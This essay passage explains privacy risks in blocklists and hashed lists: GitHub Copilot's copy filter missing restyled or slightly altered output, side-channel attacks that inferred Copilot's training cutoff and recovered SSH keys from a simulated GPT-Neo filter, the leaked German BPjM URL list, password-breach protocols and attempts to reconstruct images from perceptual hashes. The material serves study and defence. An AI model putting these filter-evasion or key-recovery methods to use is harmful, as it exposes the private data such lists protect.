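Copilot's own filter had similar trouble in 2022. With blocking switched on, Copilot did not complete a famous function from the video game *Quake*. But when the researchers changed the style of their request, it wrote the function in that style and the filter did not recognise it. Copilot's output also got past the filter without anyone trying to evade it, because it differed from the training text in capitalisation, spacing or small errors. GitHub said at the time that the filter ignored spacing.

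Ippolito and colleagues conclude that blocking exact copies is necessary but not sufficient, and that it gives a "false sense of privacy". If a model repeats someone's medical history with two commas missing, it has disclosed just as much, but a developer who tests only for exact copies would miss the disclosure.

A filter could also count near copies as matches, but someone would have to decide how similar a passage must be to count. Ippolito and colleagues doubt that anyone can list in advance all the ways a capable model might rephrase a passage. A looser definition would also block more harmless material, as it does with perceptual hashes.

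Their argument is strongest for prose. A phone number with a wrong digit doesn't reach its owner, and a secret key with a wrong character doesn't work, although someone who suspected an error might be able to correct it.

The Copilot results are four years old. GitHub describes a check of about 150 characters that includes near matches, much as it did in 2022, but may have improved the matching since then.

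### What a blocked reply reveals

*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) describes another problem, which would remain even if a filter caught every exact and near copy. Any text that such a filter lets through cannot be on its list. This inference becomes more certain as the filter becomes more reliable.

Showing that something is on the list is harder. If the model doesn't write a passage, either the filter blocked it or the model generated other words. A user who can switch the filter off, as individual Copilot subscribers can, may be able to tell which happened by comparing replies with the filter on and off. If the filter is always on, an attacker must first make the model so likely to write the passage that its absence suggests the filter blocked it. With ChatGPT's blocked names, a distinctive error message removed most of the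 doubt.

Debenedetti and colleagues used this principle to estimate when Copilot's training data ended. They chose tqdm, a popular code library that programmers often update, and randomly sampled changes made to it over the years. For each change, they tested whether Copilot could write the new code with the filter on. Copilot could write only some of the code added before October 2021, but all of the code added afterward. They concluded that the training data probably ended in October 2021, which was also the cutoff for other OpenAI models of the time. The method worked even though they didn't know how the filter operated and the filter seemed to match text only loosely.

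This disclosed a fact about the product, not about any person, and the code was already public. GitHub now refreshes the index every few months, so the same test today would probably show the date of the last refresh, which may differ from the date the training data ended. A filter can reveal what is in the training data only if its list closely follows that data.

### Recovering keys that the model never learned

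Debenedetti and colleagues then examined what could happen if such a list contained secrets. They simulated a permanent filter for three GPT-Neo models, using a Bloom filter that held every run of 20 tokens in the training data. They also added 1,000 OpenSSH private keys, which people use to log in to other computers, to the filter. The models had not learned these keys, so they could not repeat them from memory.

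By observing what the filter blocked, the researchers recovered about 90% of the keys.

| GPT-Neo model | Keys recovered | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 90.3% | 376,000 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 90.0% | 338,000 |
| 2.7 billion parameters | 89.8% | 344,000 |

These models could disclose the keys only because of the filter, which was intended to protect the training data.

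This result is consistent with the earlier point that a long random key is safe to store as a plain hash. Nobody could guess a whole key, and the researchers never saw the stored list. But the filter checked short runs of text, so its behaviour revealed information about parts of a key, which have far fewer possible values than the whole.

A filter that catches partial copies of a listed item, such as a key, necessarily reveals something about parts of that item. A filter that reacted only to the complete key would not have this weakness, because an attacker would have to produce the entire key to learn anything, but it would let the model print all but the last character.

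Some security systems record users' requests to detect attacks spread over several accounts, which creates a sensitive list as a by-product. They reject any request that closely resembles an earlier one. In another experiment in the study, Debenedetti and colleagues submitted 1,000 images to such a system as ordinary users, then tested these and 1,000 others. From the rejections alone, they could tell with perfect accuracy which images users had already submitted.

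### How serious the threat is

The key-recovery test shows what is possible under favourable conditions, but a real attacker would face several obstacles. The researchers designed the filter themselves and put the secrets in it. Copilot's filter was the only widely used one they knew of that covered a model's whole training data, and its list contained only public code.

They also assumed that the attacker knew how the secret text began. This is reasonable for private keys, because the files share a standard first line, and plausible for medical forms and contracts based on a public template. A private letter is much safer, since an outsider would not know its opening words.

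The models were small and are now old. The success rate hardly changed between the smallest model and one more than 20 times its size, so a lack of capability doesn't seem to have limited the attack. Modern systems could make the attack easier, because when a model follows instructions more reliably, a missing reply is stronger evidence of a filter. They could also make it harder, because a chatbot that refuses to print any private key gives the same response whether or not the key is on the list.

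The number of queries is probably the greatest obstacle. Recovering a single key would take about four days at one query a second, and recovering all 1,000 would take about 340 million queries. A company that limits or monitors queries should be able to notice this.

These obstacles do little to protect someone whose name or phone number the attacker already knows, because checking whether a single item is on the list may take only a few queries. For a blocklist of personal details, such a check is the more realistic danger.

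### Possible defences

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's record can change a system's behaviour only slightly. Developers can train models with this guarantee, but Debenedetti and colleagues point out that it would not have stopped their attack, because the filter checks output against its list regardless of what the model has learned.

Private training doesn't remove the need for a filter either. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) explains that limiting what outsiders can infer about the training data doesn't by itself stop a model from producing a particular string, which it might generate for unrelated reasons. This could be what happened with Fernando's phone number.

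*ISACL* (2025) proposes using the model's internal state to predict whether a reply will leak training text before the model writes any of it. This could stop a leak earlier than a check on the finished text. But if the system refuses only when it detects training text, a user can still learn something from the refusal.

Tirmazi proposes Bloom filters that satisfy differential privacy by randomly flipping some of the stored bits. Changing a 1 to a 0 can make the filter miss a listed item, while changing a 0 to a 1 adds false matches. The randomness limits what anyone can learn from the stored bits, and therefore from the answers the filter computes from them.

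However, this protection makes a blocklist less accurate. Under fairly strict differential privacy, putting an item on the list can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 2.7. Suppose a filter must stop a listed passage 99% of the time, and so lets it through 1% of the time. If the passage were not on the list, the filter could let it through at most 2.7% of the time, so it would have to block more than 97% of harmless text. A looser limit, a factor of 148, would allow the filter to stop 99% of listed passages and under 1% of others, but a user who saw it block a passage would then have strong evidence that the passage was on the list.

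## Hashed web addresses and leaked passwords

The researchers who attacked the simulated GPT-Neo filter never saw its stored list. Some list holders give a hashed copy of their list to everyone who runs the filter, so only the hashing protects the entries. Germany's regulator for harmful media distributed a list of websites this way for years. In July 2014, an anonymous hacker published about 3,000 of the addresses in readable form.

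### A secret list inside home routers

The regulator, then called the BPjM, kept an index of media that it considered harmful to children. The sections on books, films and games are public, but those on websites are secret so that nobody can use them to find the restricted material, according to the German parliament's research service in *Zugang zu den nicht öffentlichen Teilen der Liste jugendgefährdender Medien* (2021). In 2013, a court in Cologne refused a freedom of information request for the secret sections, reasoning that their release could endanger public safety.

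German authorities can often do little about a website based abroad except have it filtered out. The BPjM therefore put the addresses of foreign sites in a file, the BPjM module, for companies to build into parental-control software. Home routers also included the file, and search engines including Google and Yahoo agreed to drop listed addresses from their results. Techdirt's *German Government Tries To Censor Publication Of Its List Of Censored Websites* (2014) reports that software and hardware companies received the list once a month.

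The module contained hashes of the addresses, computed with an older function called MD5. According to Motherboard's *Germany is threatening the new Geocities over a secret censorship list*, the hacker logged in to a router and copied the file. In *Interview with BPjM-Leaker*, published by the German news site netzpolitik.org, the hacker recalled needing two evenings to work out the format. It used one hash for a site's domain (such as example.com) and another for the rest of the address. Over several months, the hacker then collected long lists of domain names, hashed them and looked for matches.

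Techdirt puts the number of entries at more than 3,000, while Motherboard gives nearly 3,000 in one place and around 3,700 in another.

The BPjM (2014) replied in its official bulletin that nobody had broken the hashing. It said someone had merely hashed likely addresses from public website directories and compared the results with the module. The agency conceded that this had identified some entries but refused to confirm how many.

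A separate regulator, the KJM, threatened netzpolitik.org with a criminal complaint for linking to the list, claiming that the link made child pornography available. It also asked Neocities, the American company hosting the list, to take it offline. *BPjM-Leak*, another netzpolitik.org article, reports that Neocities and the hacker agreed to remove the addresses while the company sought legal advice. Copies had already spread to other sites.

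### Guessing a web address

The BPjM described the attack accurately, but its description was a weak defence. If a web address is in a public directory, an attacker doesn't need to reverse its hash, because they can hash the listed addresses and look for matches. There were about 280 million registered domain names in 2014. Collecting them took longer than hashing them, since a machine that computes a billion hashes a second could hash them all in under a third of a second.

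A long list also makes guessing more efficient, because an attacker can hash each guess once and compare the result with every entry. Karakuzu Aslan, Pünter and Dörr (2026) call attacks on many hashes at once particularly effective. Their password recovery system uses a Bloom filter to discard guesses that match none of the hashes.

Neocities' founder, Kyle Drake, correctly told Motherboard that MD5 had been broken for years. Its known weakness is that people can construct two different inputs with the same hash, which doesn't help anyone work out which address produced a given hash. The same guesses would have succeeded against SHA-256, only somewhat more slowly. A salt or secret key would not have helped much either, because the router would have had to store it alongside the hashes.

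The two-part format made the hacker's task easier because separate hashes let an attacker identify the site first and then search for the page. Domains are easy to guess, but the rest of an address can be almost anything. A single hash of the whole address would have protected individual pages better, though not entries that covered an entire site.

Publication also exposed the list's mistakes. The hacker estimated that the questionable content was still accessible on only 50 to 60% of the listed domains. Some page addresses ended in a stray slash, so their hashes never matched those of the real pages. Another entry contained the German words for "any name", apparently because an official thought this would block every variation of the address, which exact hashes cannot do. The list also blocked all the sales listings on Discogs, a music marketplace, probably because of one banned album.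 The companies that installed the module could not notice these errors, because they saw only hashes.

The BPjM would also tell people by email whether a particular site was on the secret list. In 2021, it offered to check links for members of parliament, who have no legal right to see the list. The agency would notice if someone emailed it about 280 million domains, but anyone with a copy of the module could check that many in private.

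The agency became the BzKJ in 2021, according to Bundesregierung's *Indizierungspraxis der Bundeszentrale für Kinder- und Jugendmedienschutz* (2026). The module still exists after the leak and the name change. Rohde & Schwarz's *BPJM*, a page from a firewall manual, still lists a category of sites that the module blocks.

### The legal status of a hash

Most of the German entries identified websites. If a list identifies people instead, privacy law may apply to everyone who holds a copy, depending on whether hashed entries still count as personal data.

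The FTC, the American regulator, states its position in the title of its 2024 post, *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous*. DLA Piper's *FTC reiterates that hashed and pseudonymized data is still identifiable data* (2024) quotes the post's warning that hashes "can still be used to identify users". Someone may be able to guess the data behind a hash, but JD Supra's *Hashing Doesn't Mean De-Identifying* explains that a company can also use the hash of an email address to track a person over time, even if it never recovers the address. The FTC post is not a new law, but FTC staff say they will act against companies that make deceptive claims about privacy.

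In the EU, the answer can depend on who holds the data. The leading case concerns the Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the SRB collected comments from its former shareholders and creditors and sent some of them to the consultancy Deloitte. According to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*, the SRB first replaced the names with random codes that only it could link back to people. Several of the shareholders and creditors complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data.

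In September 2025, the EU's highest court held that pseudonymised data is not personal data "in all cases and for every person", according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025). If the codes effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal data for that recipient. But the court judged the SRB's duty to inform people from the SRB's point of view when it collected their comments, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify them. The court set aside the lower court's judgment and, according to EUR-Lex's *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025), sent the case back.

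The case arose under a regulation that covers only EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation identically, so the reasoning matters for companies too.

Deloitte could not turn the SRB's random codes into names without the SRB's records, but a developer can reverse a plain hash of a phone number by hashing every possible number to find the one that matches. The developer would probably struggle to argue that a list of such hashes was anonymous in its hands. If somebody else had hashed the numbers with a secret key and kept the key, the developer would be in a position more like Deloitte's, at least until an entry matched a number in its model's output. Whoever collected the numbers would still have to tell people who was receiving their data.

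### California's deletion list

California now distributes a list of hashed personal details to data brokers, companies that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. Its Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) lets residents ask all registered brokers at once to delete their data. Since 1 August 2026, brokers have had to retrieve and process these requests at least every 45 days, according to *Processing DROP requests* by the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy).

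The DROP list resembles the suppression lists that marketers keep, but the California Privacy Protection Agency uses that term only for lists that businesses maintain and calls its own a deletion list. The deletion list has six parts, and a broker must generally download every part that matches the kinds of data it holds. The agency's *DROP Technical and API Reference Documentation* (2026) describes how to prepare and hash each identifier.

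| Part of the list | Form before hashing | How easy it is to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Last ten digits | 10 billion possible values |
| Email address | Lower case, otherwise unchanged | Easy with a directory of addresses |
| Name, birth date and ZIP code | Four standardised fields | About 1.5 billion combinations for a known name |
| Name and vehicle number | Names and a 17-character number | Easy with vehicle records |
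| Mobile advertising ID | 32 hexadecimal characters | Infeasible without a list of real IDs |
| Connected TV ID | 8 to 32 letters and digits | Depends on its length and pattern |

All six parts use SHA-256. For an entry that combines several details, CalPrivacy hashes each detail separately, joins the hashes and hashes the result. The second round of hashing adds little protection, because an attacker can hash every birth date and ZIP code once and reuse the results. The table's figure of 1.5 billion assumes 100 years of birth dates and about 41,000 ZIP codes.

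The hashing instructions from the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) mention no salt or secret key. Its regulations, *Data Broker Registration and Accessible Deletion Mechanism*, specify that the hashing algorithm comes with the list. Each broker has to compute the same hashes from its own records, so under this arrangement any secret would have to go to every broker, each of which pays $6,000 a year to register.

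A broker could therefore recover every phone number on the list in about ten seconds, including numbers it had never held. It would also learn that each number probably belongs to a Californian who wants brokers to delete their data. The protection is mainly legal. The regulations require brokers to restrict access to information from DROP and report breaches immediately.

After its first full download, a broker normally receives only new or amended requests. Any broker that wants to recognise the same people when it buys more data next year has to keep the earlier hashes, which makes it another holder of the list.

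For each entry, the broker also reports back to the state whether it deleted the person's data, found only exempt data or found nothing. CalPrivacy can use these reports to check compliance, but the reports also show which brokers held information about the person behind each entry.

The matching rules prevent many missed matches by requiring brokers to standardise records before hashing them. "Björn O'Connor-López" becomes "bjornoconnorlopez", for example, and brokers must apply any further standardisation that they know will improve matching. CalPrivacy's *Getting ready for deletion request processing* (2026) repeats the instruction to standardise first. But if a broker has someone's old ZIP code, the combined hash of their name, birth date and ZIP code will not match.

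Standardisation can also cause false matches. Because the platform keeps only the last ten digits of a phone number, numbers from different countries can have the same hash. If several people in a broker's records share a listed identifier, the broker can opt them all out of the sale of their data instead of deleting it.

### Checking a password by its prefix

Services that check for leaked passwords have a different privacy problem. The passwords on the list have already leaked, so the password the user wants to check needs the most protection. If the user sends the service the whole password, or a plain hash of it, the service may learn a password that had not leaked.

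Have I Been Pwned, a site run by the Australian security researcher Troy Hunt, lets people check passwords without sending them. By February 2018, Hunt had collected about 502 million leaked passwords and stored them as SHA-1 hashes. A check has four steps:

1. The user's software hashes the password, which gives a string of 40 hexadecimal characters.
2. It sends only the first five characters, the prefix, to the service.
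3. The service returns the other 35 characters of every listed hash with that prefix, along with the number of times each password has appeared in breaches.
4. The user's software checks whether the rest of its own hash is among them.

There are 16⁵, or 1,048,576, possible prefixes. Hunt reported that each prefix returned between 381 and 584 hashes in the 2018 version, with an average of 478. That is less than 20 kilobytes of text, and the server does not have to do any cryptography. By December 2021, the list had grown to 847 million passwords, or about 808 per prefix.

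The prefix still reveals something about the password, because an attacker who knows it can skip any common password whose hash starts with different characters. In *Protocols for Checking Compromised Credentials* (2019), Li, Pal and colleagues found that knowing the prefix can make guessing someone's login up to 12 times more effective in some settings.

A prefix query would reveal more about a phone number. There are 506 million registrable US mobile numbers and about a million prefixes, so each prefix matches about 480 numbers. If the service also knew the person's area code, it would often have only one or two candidates left.

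The prefix query was never meant to keep the list secret, and anyone can download all the hashes. In 2017, the password-cracking group CynoSure Prime recovered the passwords behind all but 116 of the roughly 320 million hashes in an earlier version. *How viable is password cracking in digital forensic investigation* (2021) used Have I Been Pwned data covering 3.9 billion accounts to study the words and fragments people use to build passwords, an analysis that requires readable passwords.

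This does limited harm because the passwords had already leaked and the list does not link them to usernames. A blocklist of private phone numbers would need more protection.

### An OPRF with small numbers

Google wanted to check usernames and passwords together, so that it would warn people when their own login had leaked, but not when a stranger's login with the same password had. A list of these pairs is more dangerous than a list of passwords alone, because each recovered entry may open someone's account. If Google sent users plain hashes from this list, the users could test guesses against the hashes on their own computers.

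A keyed hash would prevent this as long as Google kept the key to itself. But the user would then have to send the item to Google's server to be hashed, and Google was not supposed to see it. An oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF) solves this by letting the user disguise the item before sending it and remove the disguise from the hash that Google returns.

As a small example, suppose both sides calculate modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. The user's item hashes to 4. The user chooses a secret blinding exponent, 3, and the server has a secret key, 5.

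1. The user raises 4 to the power 3. The result is 64, which leaves a remainder of 18, so the user sends 18.
2. The server raises 18 to the power 5, gets a remainder of 3, and returns 3.
3. The user raises 3 to the power 4. The result is 81, which leaves a remainder of 12.

Raising the item directly to the power of the server's key gives the same answer, since 4⁵ is 1,024, which also leaves a remainder of 12. The user has obtained the item's keyed value without learning the key.

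The last step uses the exponent 4 to remove the blinding. Modulo 23, the powers of 4 repeat every 11 steps. Raising any of these numbers to the power 3 and then to the power 4 is the same as raising it to the power 12, which is one more than 11, so it gives back the original number. This leaves the server's exponent in place.

The server received only the number 18, which isn't enough to identify the item as 4. An item of 2 with a blinding exponent of 6 would also have produced 18, as would an item of 3 with an exponent of 9. With numbers this small, the user could find the server's key by trying exponents until one turned 18 into 3. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody could try every exponent.

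To check for a match, the server raises every listed item to the power of its key in advance. If the list contains 4 and 9, the transformed list contains 12 and 8. The user receives this list, finds 12 on it and knows that the item is listed. The user cannot tell which item the 8 stands for and would need the server's help to test any guess. The server does not learn whether there was a match, because the user makes the comparison.

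The server still holds the list and the key. A thief who stole both could test guesses offline, as the German hacker did. Some systems split the key among several servers to make this harder.

### Google's password check

Kurt Thomas, who was lead author on the 2023 blocklisting paper, published Google's protocol with other colleagues in *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting* (2019). Google's server held more than 4 billion leaked username and password pairs. Sending the whole transformed list to every user would have been impractical, so the protocol combined an OPRF with a prefix query.

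The user's browser sent a blinded value and the first two bytes of the hash of the username and password. Two bytes have 65,536 possible values, so each reply had to cover about 61,000 entries. Even at 16 bytes per entry, the reply for one login would be about a megabyte. The browser also used a deliberately slow hash function, so making large numbers of guesses took a lot of computation.

Thomas and his colleagues tested the system with a browser extension that nearly 670,000 people used for 21 million logins. They found that 1.5% of the logins involved a leaked username and password, and that 26% of the warnings led users to choose a new password at least as strong as the old one.

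The prefix revealed a little about the user's password, although the blinded value did not. Li and colleagues proposed taking the prefix from the username alone. Google did this when it built the check into its Chrome browser in December 2019, using three bytes of the username's hash. This reduced each reply to about 250 entries and stopped the prefix from revealing anything about the password, but Google learned slightly more about the username.

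### From passwords to chatbot output

The same protocol could connect an AI developer to an outside list holder. The developer would take the user's role and send a blinded version of each phone number its model wrote. The list holder would never see the numbers or the conversations.

The amount of data transferred depends on the length of the list. If a chatbot writes ten million phone numbers a day, replies as large as those in Google's first version would total about ten terabytes daily. But a blocklist of a million entries, at 32 bytes each, would take up only 32 megabytes, so the developer could download the transformed list once and then send a short blinded query for each number. This approach also avoids revealing a prefix, and Kales and colleagues (2019) use it for address books in *Mobile Private Contact Discovery at Scale*.

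That download would be much safer than the German module because the key would stay with the list holder. A thief who took the developer's copy would have to query the list holder to test each guess, although the developer could still test some guesses within its normal quota.

Like an ordinary hash, an OPRF compares exact values. This works for passwords, because a login fails if a single character is wrong. But matching altered photographs privately also requires a perceptual hash.

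Germany could have used an OPRF to keep its list out of the routers. Each router would then have had to contact a server whenever its owner visited a new site. The server would not have learned which site it was, but it could have recorded when each household was browsing.

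## Intimate images hashed on the victim's own device

The protocols that protect leaked passwords compare exact values, so they don't suit photographs. Another problem is that, for someone who fears a former partner will post an intimate picture, the obvious way to have it blocked in advance is to give it to the company.

In November 2017, Facebook asked people to do exactly that. It was already hashing intimate images that users had reported, to stop others from posting them again. But by the time someone reports a picture, "the devastation and initial harm has already happened", as Facebook's head of safety, Antigone Davis, put it in Refinery29's *Facebook Wants To Stop Revenge Porn Before It Begins* (2018). Facebook therefore ran a small pilot in Australia for pictures that nobody had posted yet. Davis, in *The Facts*, describes the procedure:

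1. The person fills in a form on the website of the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator.
2. They send the picture to themselves on Facebook Messenger, which shows Facebook which picture they mean.
3. The Commissioner's office, which never has access to the picture, tells Facebook about the request.
4. A specially trained Facebook employee looks at the picture and hashes it.
5. Facebook keeps the hash, blocks any upload that matches it and asks the person to delete the Messenger message. Once they do, Facebook deletes the picture from its servers.

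Facebook went ahead despite objections from security experts and victim advocates, according to Computerworld's *Facebook revenge porn pilot proceeds despite concerns*. In May 2018 the company launched a pilot in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States.

The computer scientist Steven Bellovin gave the scheme "guarded approval" in *Facebook's Initiative Against "Revenge Porn"* (2017). He was glad that Facebook would keep only hashes, since a database of the pictures would be "a very attractive target for some people". But each picture still had to pass through Facebook's servers and be viewed by an employee, and it stayed on the servers until the user remembered to delete the message. Bellovin was most concerned that scammers might set up fake submission sites and collect pictures from frightened people.

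Critics had suggested computing the hash on the user's own device. Facebook replied that this would mean making its hash function public, and people would then find ways around it. Bellovin wasn't entirely convinced, because the function would probably leak eventually anyway. Another suggestion was that Facebook's staff look at a picture only if somebody later tried to post it. Bellovin doubted this would work well, because the staff would have to review each match almost immediately. He also thought some human review was almost certainly necessary to stop people from submitting pictures that weren't theirs.

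### How StopNCII and Take It Down work

Facebook gave up its argument for secrecy in 2019, when it published the code of a perceptual hash function called PDQ. Two years later its parent company, Meta, and the British online safety charity SWGfL launched StopNCII.org, which adopted both of the critics' suggestions. NCII stands for non-consensual intimate images. *How StopNCII.org Works* and StopNCII.org's *FAQ* describe the process:

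1. The person selects up to 20 pictures or videos on their phone or computer.
2. Software running on the device computes a hash of each one. The pictures stay where they are.
3. The device sends the hashes to StopNCII.org's bank, and the person receives a case number and a PIN.
4. StopNCII.org sends the hashes to the participating platforms, which compare them with the images that users upload.
5. If an upload matches, the platform reviews it and removes it if it breaks the platform's rules.

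Nobody at the charity sees the picture, and no moderator sees it unless someone posts it. But the charity also can't check what it is adding to the bank. Only the person in the picture is allowed to submit it, but the charity can't tell from a hash who that is or whether the picture is intimate. The platforms have to catch any abuse of the system when they review matches.

StopNCII.org also avoids building the kind of file that OpenAI requires for a removal request. It does not collect names or phone numbers. Users can enter an email address to receive their case number, and a separate service keeps the address for three days. The site keeps visitors' IP addresses in its logs for up to 30 days but does not link them to cases. Someone who copied the bank would therefore get hashes without names.

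Because the charity cannot identify its users, StopNCII.org can't restore a lost case number or PIN, and anyone who loses either one can never withdraw their hashes. Even after a successful withdrawal, platforms that already have the hash may keep blocking the picture.

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American charity, runs a similar service called Take It Down for pictures of people under 18. According to an NCMEC handout (2026), the user selects a picture, and the service computes a hash and shares it with participating platforms. In 2023, the service received more than 48,000 reports and 89,000 hashes.

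### What the hashes catch

Both services require the victim to have a copy of the picture, so they can't help someone who was filmed in secret and has never seen the recording. They also work only on participating platforms, and not on encrypted messages.

StopNCII.org uses PDQ or PhotoDNA for photographs, and warns that cropping a picture or adding a filter may prevent a match. In *Assessing the Adversarial Security of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms*, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) tested how edits affect matching on 1,000 ordinary photographs. If a platform treated two PDQ hashes as a match when up to 30% of their bits differed, it would recognise every resized picture but miss 44% of those with a filter that darkens the edges. If it allowed only 10% of the bits to differ, it would miss 27% of the resized pictures and 88% of the filtered ones.

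For videos, StopNCII.org uses MD5, the same cryptographic hash function used in Germany's secret list of websites. Nobody can guess a whole video file the way they can guess a web address, so the video's hash is safe to share. But trimming one second from the video prevents a match. StopNCII.org also advises people to hash a few screenshots from the video, in case a platform shows one as a thumbnail.

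A blocked upload may also lead the uploader, such as a former partner, to conclude that the person in the picture reported it, since nobody else is supposed to. The block is weak evidence on a platform that forbids nudity, because the platform might have removed the picture anyway. It is stronger evidence on adult sites, several of which take part.

### Who holds the bank

By November 2025, people were using StopNCII.org to protect 2 million images in more than 785,000 cases, and the number of images had nearly doubled in a year (SWGfL, *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online*, 2025). SWGfL names 17 participating services, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snap, Reddit, X, Bluesky, Microsoft's Bing, OnlyFans and Aylo, the owner of Pornhub. Google announced in September 2025 that it would start using the hashes in its search engine, but it was not on SWGfL's list two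 months later.

About 15 companies run these services, and StopNCII.org sends the hashes to all of them and to every new partner that joins. A PDQ hash is 32 bytes long, so 2 million of them would take up 64 megabytes, less than many phone apps. StopNCII.org doesn't give any company the pictures, but it gives hashes of them to many companies indefinitely, whereas Facebook's pilot put the pictures themselves at risk at one company for a short time.

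The bank will probably also grow through Meta, which told SWGfL that it would soon start sharing hashes of intimate images it had removed from its own apps. Moderators will already have checked these images, which makes the entries more reliable. However, the people in the images may not know that so many other companies have received hashes of them.

### The Take It Down Act

Since 19 May 2026, the US Take It Down Act, which is separate from NCMEC's service of the same name, has required platforms to offer a way to report intimate images posted without consent. Platforms must remove the image and what the FTC (2026) calls "known identical copies" within 48 hours of a valid request. The law covers social media, messaging, image sharing and gaming services, among others. Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act* puts the penalty at up to $53,088 per violation.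 Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect* (2026) reports that the FTC has already sent warning letters.

The duty to remove an image begins only after someone has posted it, so a person facing a threat to post one still needs a service such as StopNCII.org. But the duty to remove copies gives each platform a reason to hash the images that people report. SWGfL wants platforms to share these hashes, so that a report to one leads to blocking on all of them. This would spare victims from reporting the same picture repeatedly, but more platforms would hold more hashes.

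### Rebuilding a picture from its hash

How dangerous it is to share these hashes depends on how much they reveal about the images. Microsoft has said that a PhotoDNA hash "is not reversible". Athalye tested this in *Inverting PhotoDNA* (2021) by training a neural network on pairs of pictures and hashes to generate a picture from its hash alone. The generated pictures were about as good as thumbnails and showed rough body shapes and faces.

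Most of Athalye's published examples are hand-picked, though he also shows five random ones. The network's output depended heavily on its training data. A network trained only on portraits tended to produce faces, whatever the original picture showed. PhotoDNA discards colour before it computes the hash, so any colour in the results is the network's estimate.

Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) extended this work to PDQ, the function that Take It Down uses, in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*. They found PDQ's code in the service's web page, and the output of their own copy of PDQ matched the part of the hash that the site displayed. They then attacked PDQ, PhotoDNA, a simple function called aHash, and NeuralHash, which Apple developed for a scheme it later abandoned.

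For each function, they trained a pair of neural networks on 1,000 celebrity photographs and their hashes. One network generated a picture from a hash, while the other learned to distinguish generated pictures from real ones, which pushed the first to produce more convincing images. Training took about 86 hours on a graphics card released in 2015. The researchers then tested the networks on hashes of other celebrity photographs. The reconstructions were imperfect, but many showed the right hair length, face shape and other features, along with some of the background.

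To measure the likeness, Hawkes and colleagues hashed each reconstruction and its original, then counted how many bits of the two hashes matched. They did this with three of the functions.

| Function attacked | Average similarity by aHash | By PDQ | By NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| aHash | 96.4% | 57.7% | 68.1% |
| PDQ | 65.6% | 54.8% | 59.9% |
| NeuralHash | 71.4% | 53.2% | 72.6% |
| PhotoDNA | 87.0% | 61.3% | 73.9% |

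These percentages are less alarming than they look. Two unrelated strings of random bits agree in about half their places, so a score of 50% may mean that the reconstruction has nothing in common with the original. Hawkes and colleagues argue that such a score means they have recovered half of the image's features, but this ignores chance agreement. Pictures rebuilt from PDQ hashes scored 54.8% when measured by PDQ, which is only slightly above chance. Two portraits of different people may also score above 50%.

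The highest figure, 96.4%, is also less impressive than it looks, because aHash records little more than which parts of a picture are lighter than average, and the network received exactly that information as input. A high score shows that the network put the light and dark areas in the right places.

Low PDQ scores do not prove that the hashes are safe. People recognise faces by details that a perceptual hash may ignore, and the sample reconstructions look more like their originals than the scores suggest. A better test would be whether people or face recognition software could pick the right person from a group using only the reconstruction. Hawkes and colleagues did not run such a test. They also used only celebrity faces, although they cite other research in which similar methods generated whole bodies just as well.

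### One research group, two conclusions

Madden and colleagues also tried to rebuild pictures from PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash hashes. In the first version of their paper, they concluded that all three functions leak enough information for "reliable reconstruction" if the attacker knows what kind of picture to expect. They measured the structural similarity between each reconstruction and its original, on a scale where identical pictures score 1. For celebrity faces, the average scores were 0.57 for PhotoDNA, 0.44 for PDQ and 0.29 for NeuralHash.

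The order matches the length of the hashes. PhotoDNA hashes have 1,152 bits, PDQ hashes 256 and NeuralHash hashes 96, and a longer hash can hold more information about the picture. On this evidence, StopNCII.org and its partners could reduce the risk by using PDQ instead of PhotoDNA.

Later in 2024 the group presented a new version at a workshop, under the title *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, and reported that the three functions resist both kinds of attack. The first version had also found them fairly resistant to evasion (altering a picture so that it no longer matches), but had reached a different conclusion about inversion.

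The disagreement may be partly about what counts as success. A blurred face with a similarity score of 0.44 is a failure if the aim is to recover the photograph, but it could be a serious leak if it shows a naked person with a recognisable haircut in a familiar bedroom. A PDQ hash holds only as much data as 32 typed characters, too little for a whole photograph, so the network has to fill in the rest from its training data. A stranger would struggle to tell which details in the result were real, though it would be easier for someone who already suspected whose picture it was.

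Such a person might not need to reconstruct the picture. Anyone who has both the stolen bank and a copy of the picture can find out whether someone has reported it by hashing the copy and searching the bank for that hash. Hawkes and colleagues cite interviews in which people who share intimate images worried that the hashes could be linked back to them.

### What the charities tell users

NCMEC tells Take It Down users that images and videos "cannot be reverse engineered or created from the hash values". Hawkes and colleagues call this claim "fundamentally wrong". They wrote to NCMEC twice between August and December 2023, offering details of a safer design, but received no reply. The statement was still on the website in July 2026.

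NCMEC is right that nobody can recover the original photograph from its hash, but the hash does reveal something about the picture. A teenager reading NCMEC's statement would probably think the hash reveals nothing. StopNCII.org is more careful in its FAQ. It compares a hash to a barcode and promises that the picture will not leave the device, but makes no claim about what someone could learn from the hash.

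Hawkes and colleagues advise people to submit a picture's hash only if the picture is already online or they have serious reason to think someone will soon post it. Otherwise, they argue, submitting the hash might do more harm than good. This advice seems sensible for a picture that has never left its owner's phone, but it should not discourage victims of sextortion, in which a blackmailer threatens to publish intimate pictures unless the victim sends money or more pictures. In 2023 the FBI linked this crime to more than a dozen suicides. The blackmailer already has the original, so a blurred approximation in a hash bank adds little to the danger, while blocking the picture could take away much of the blackmailer's power.

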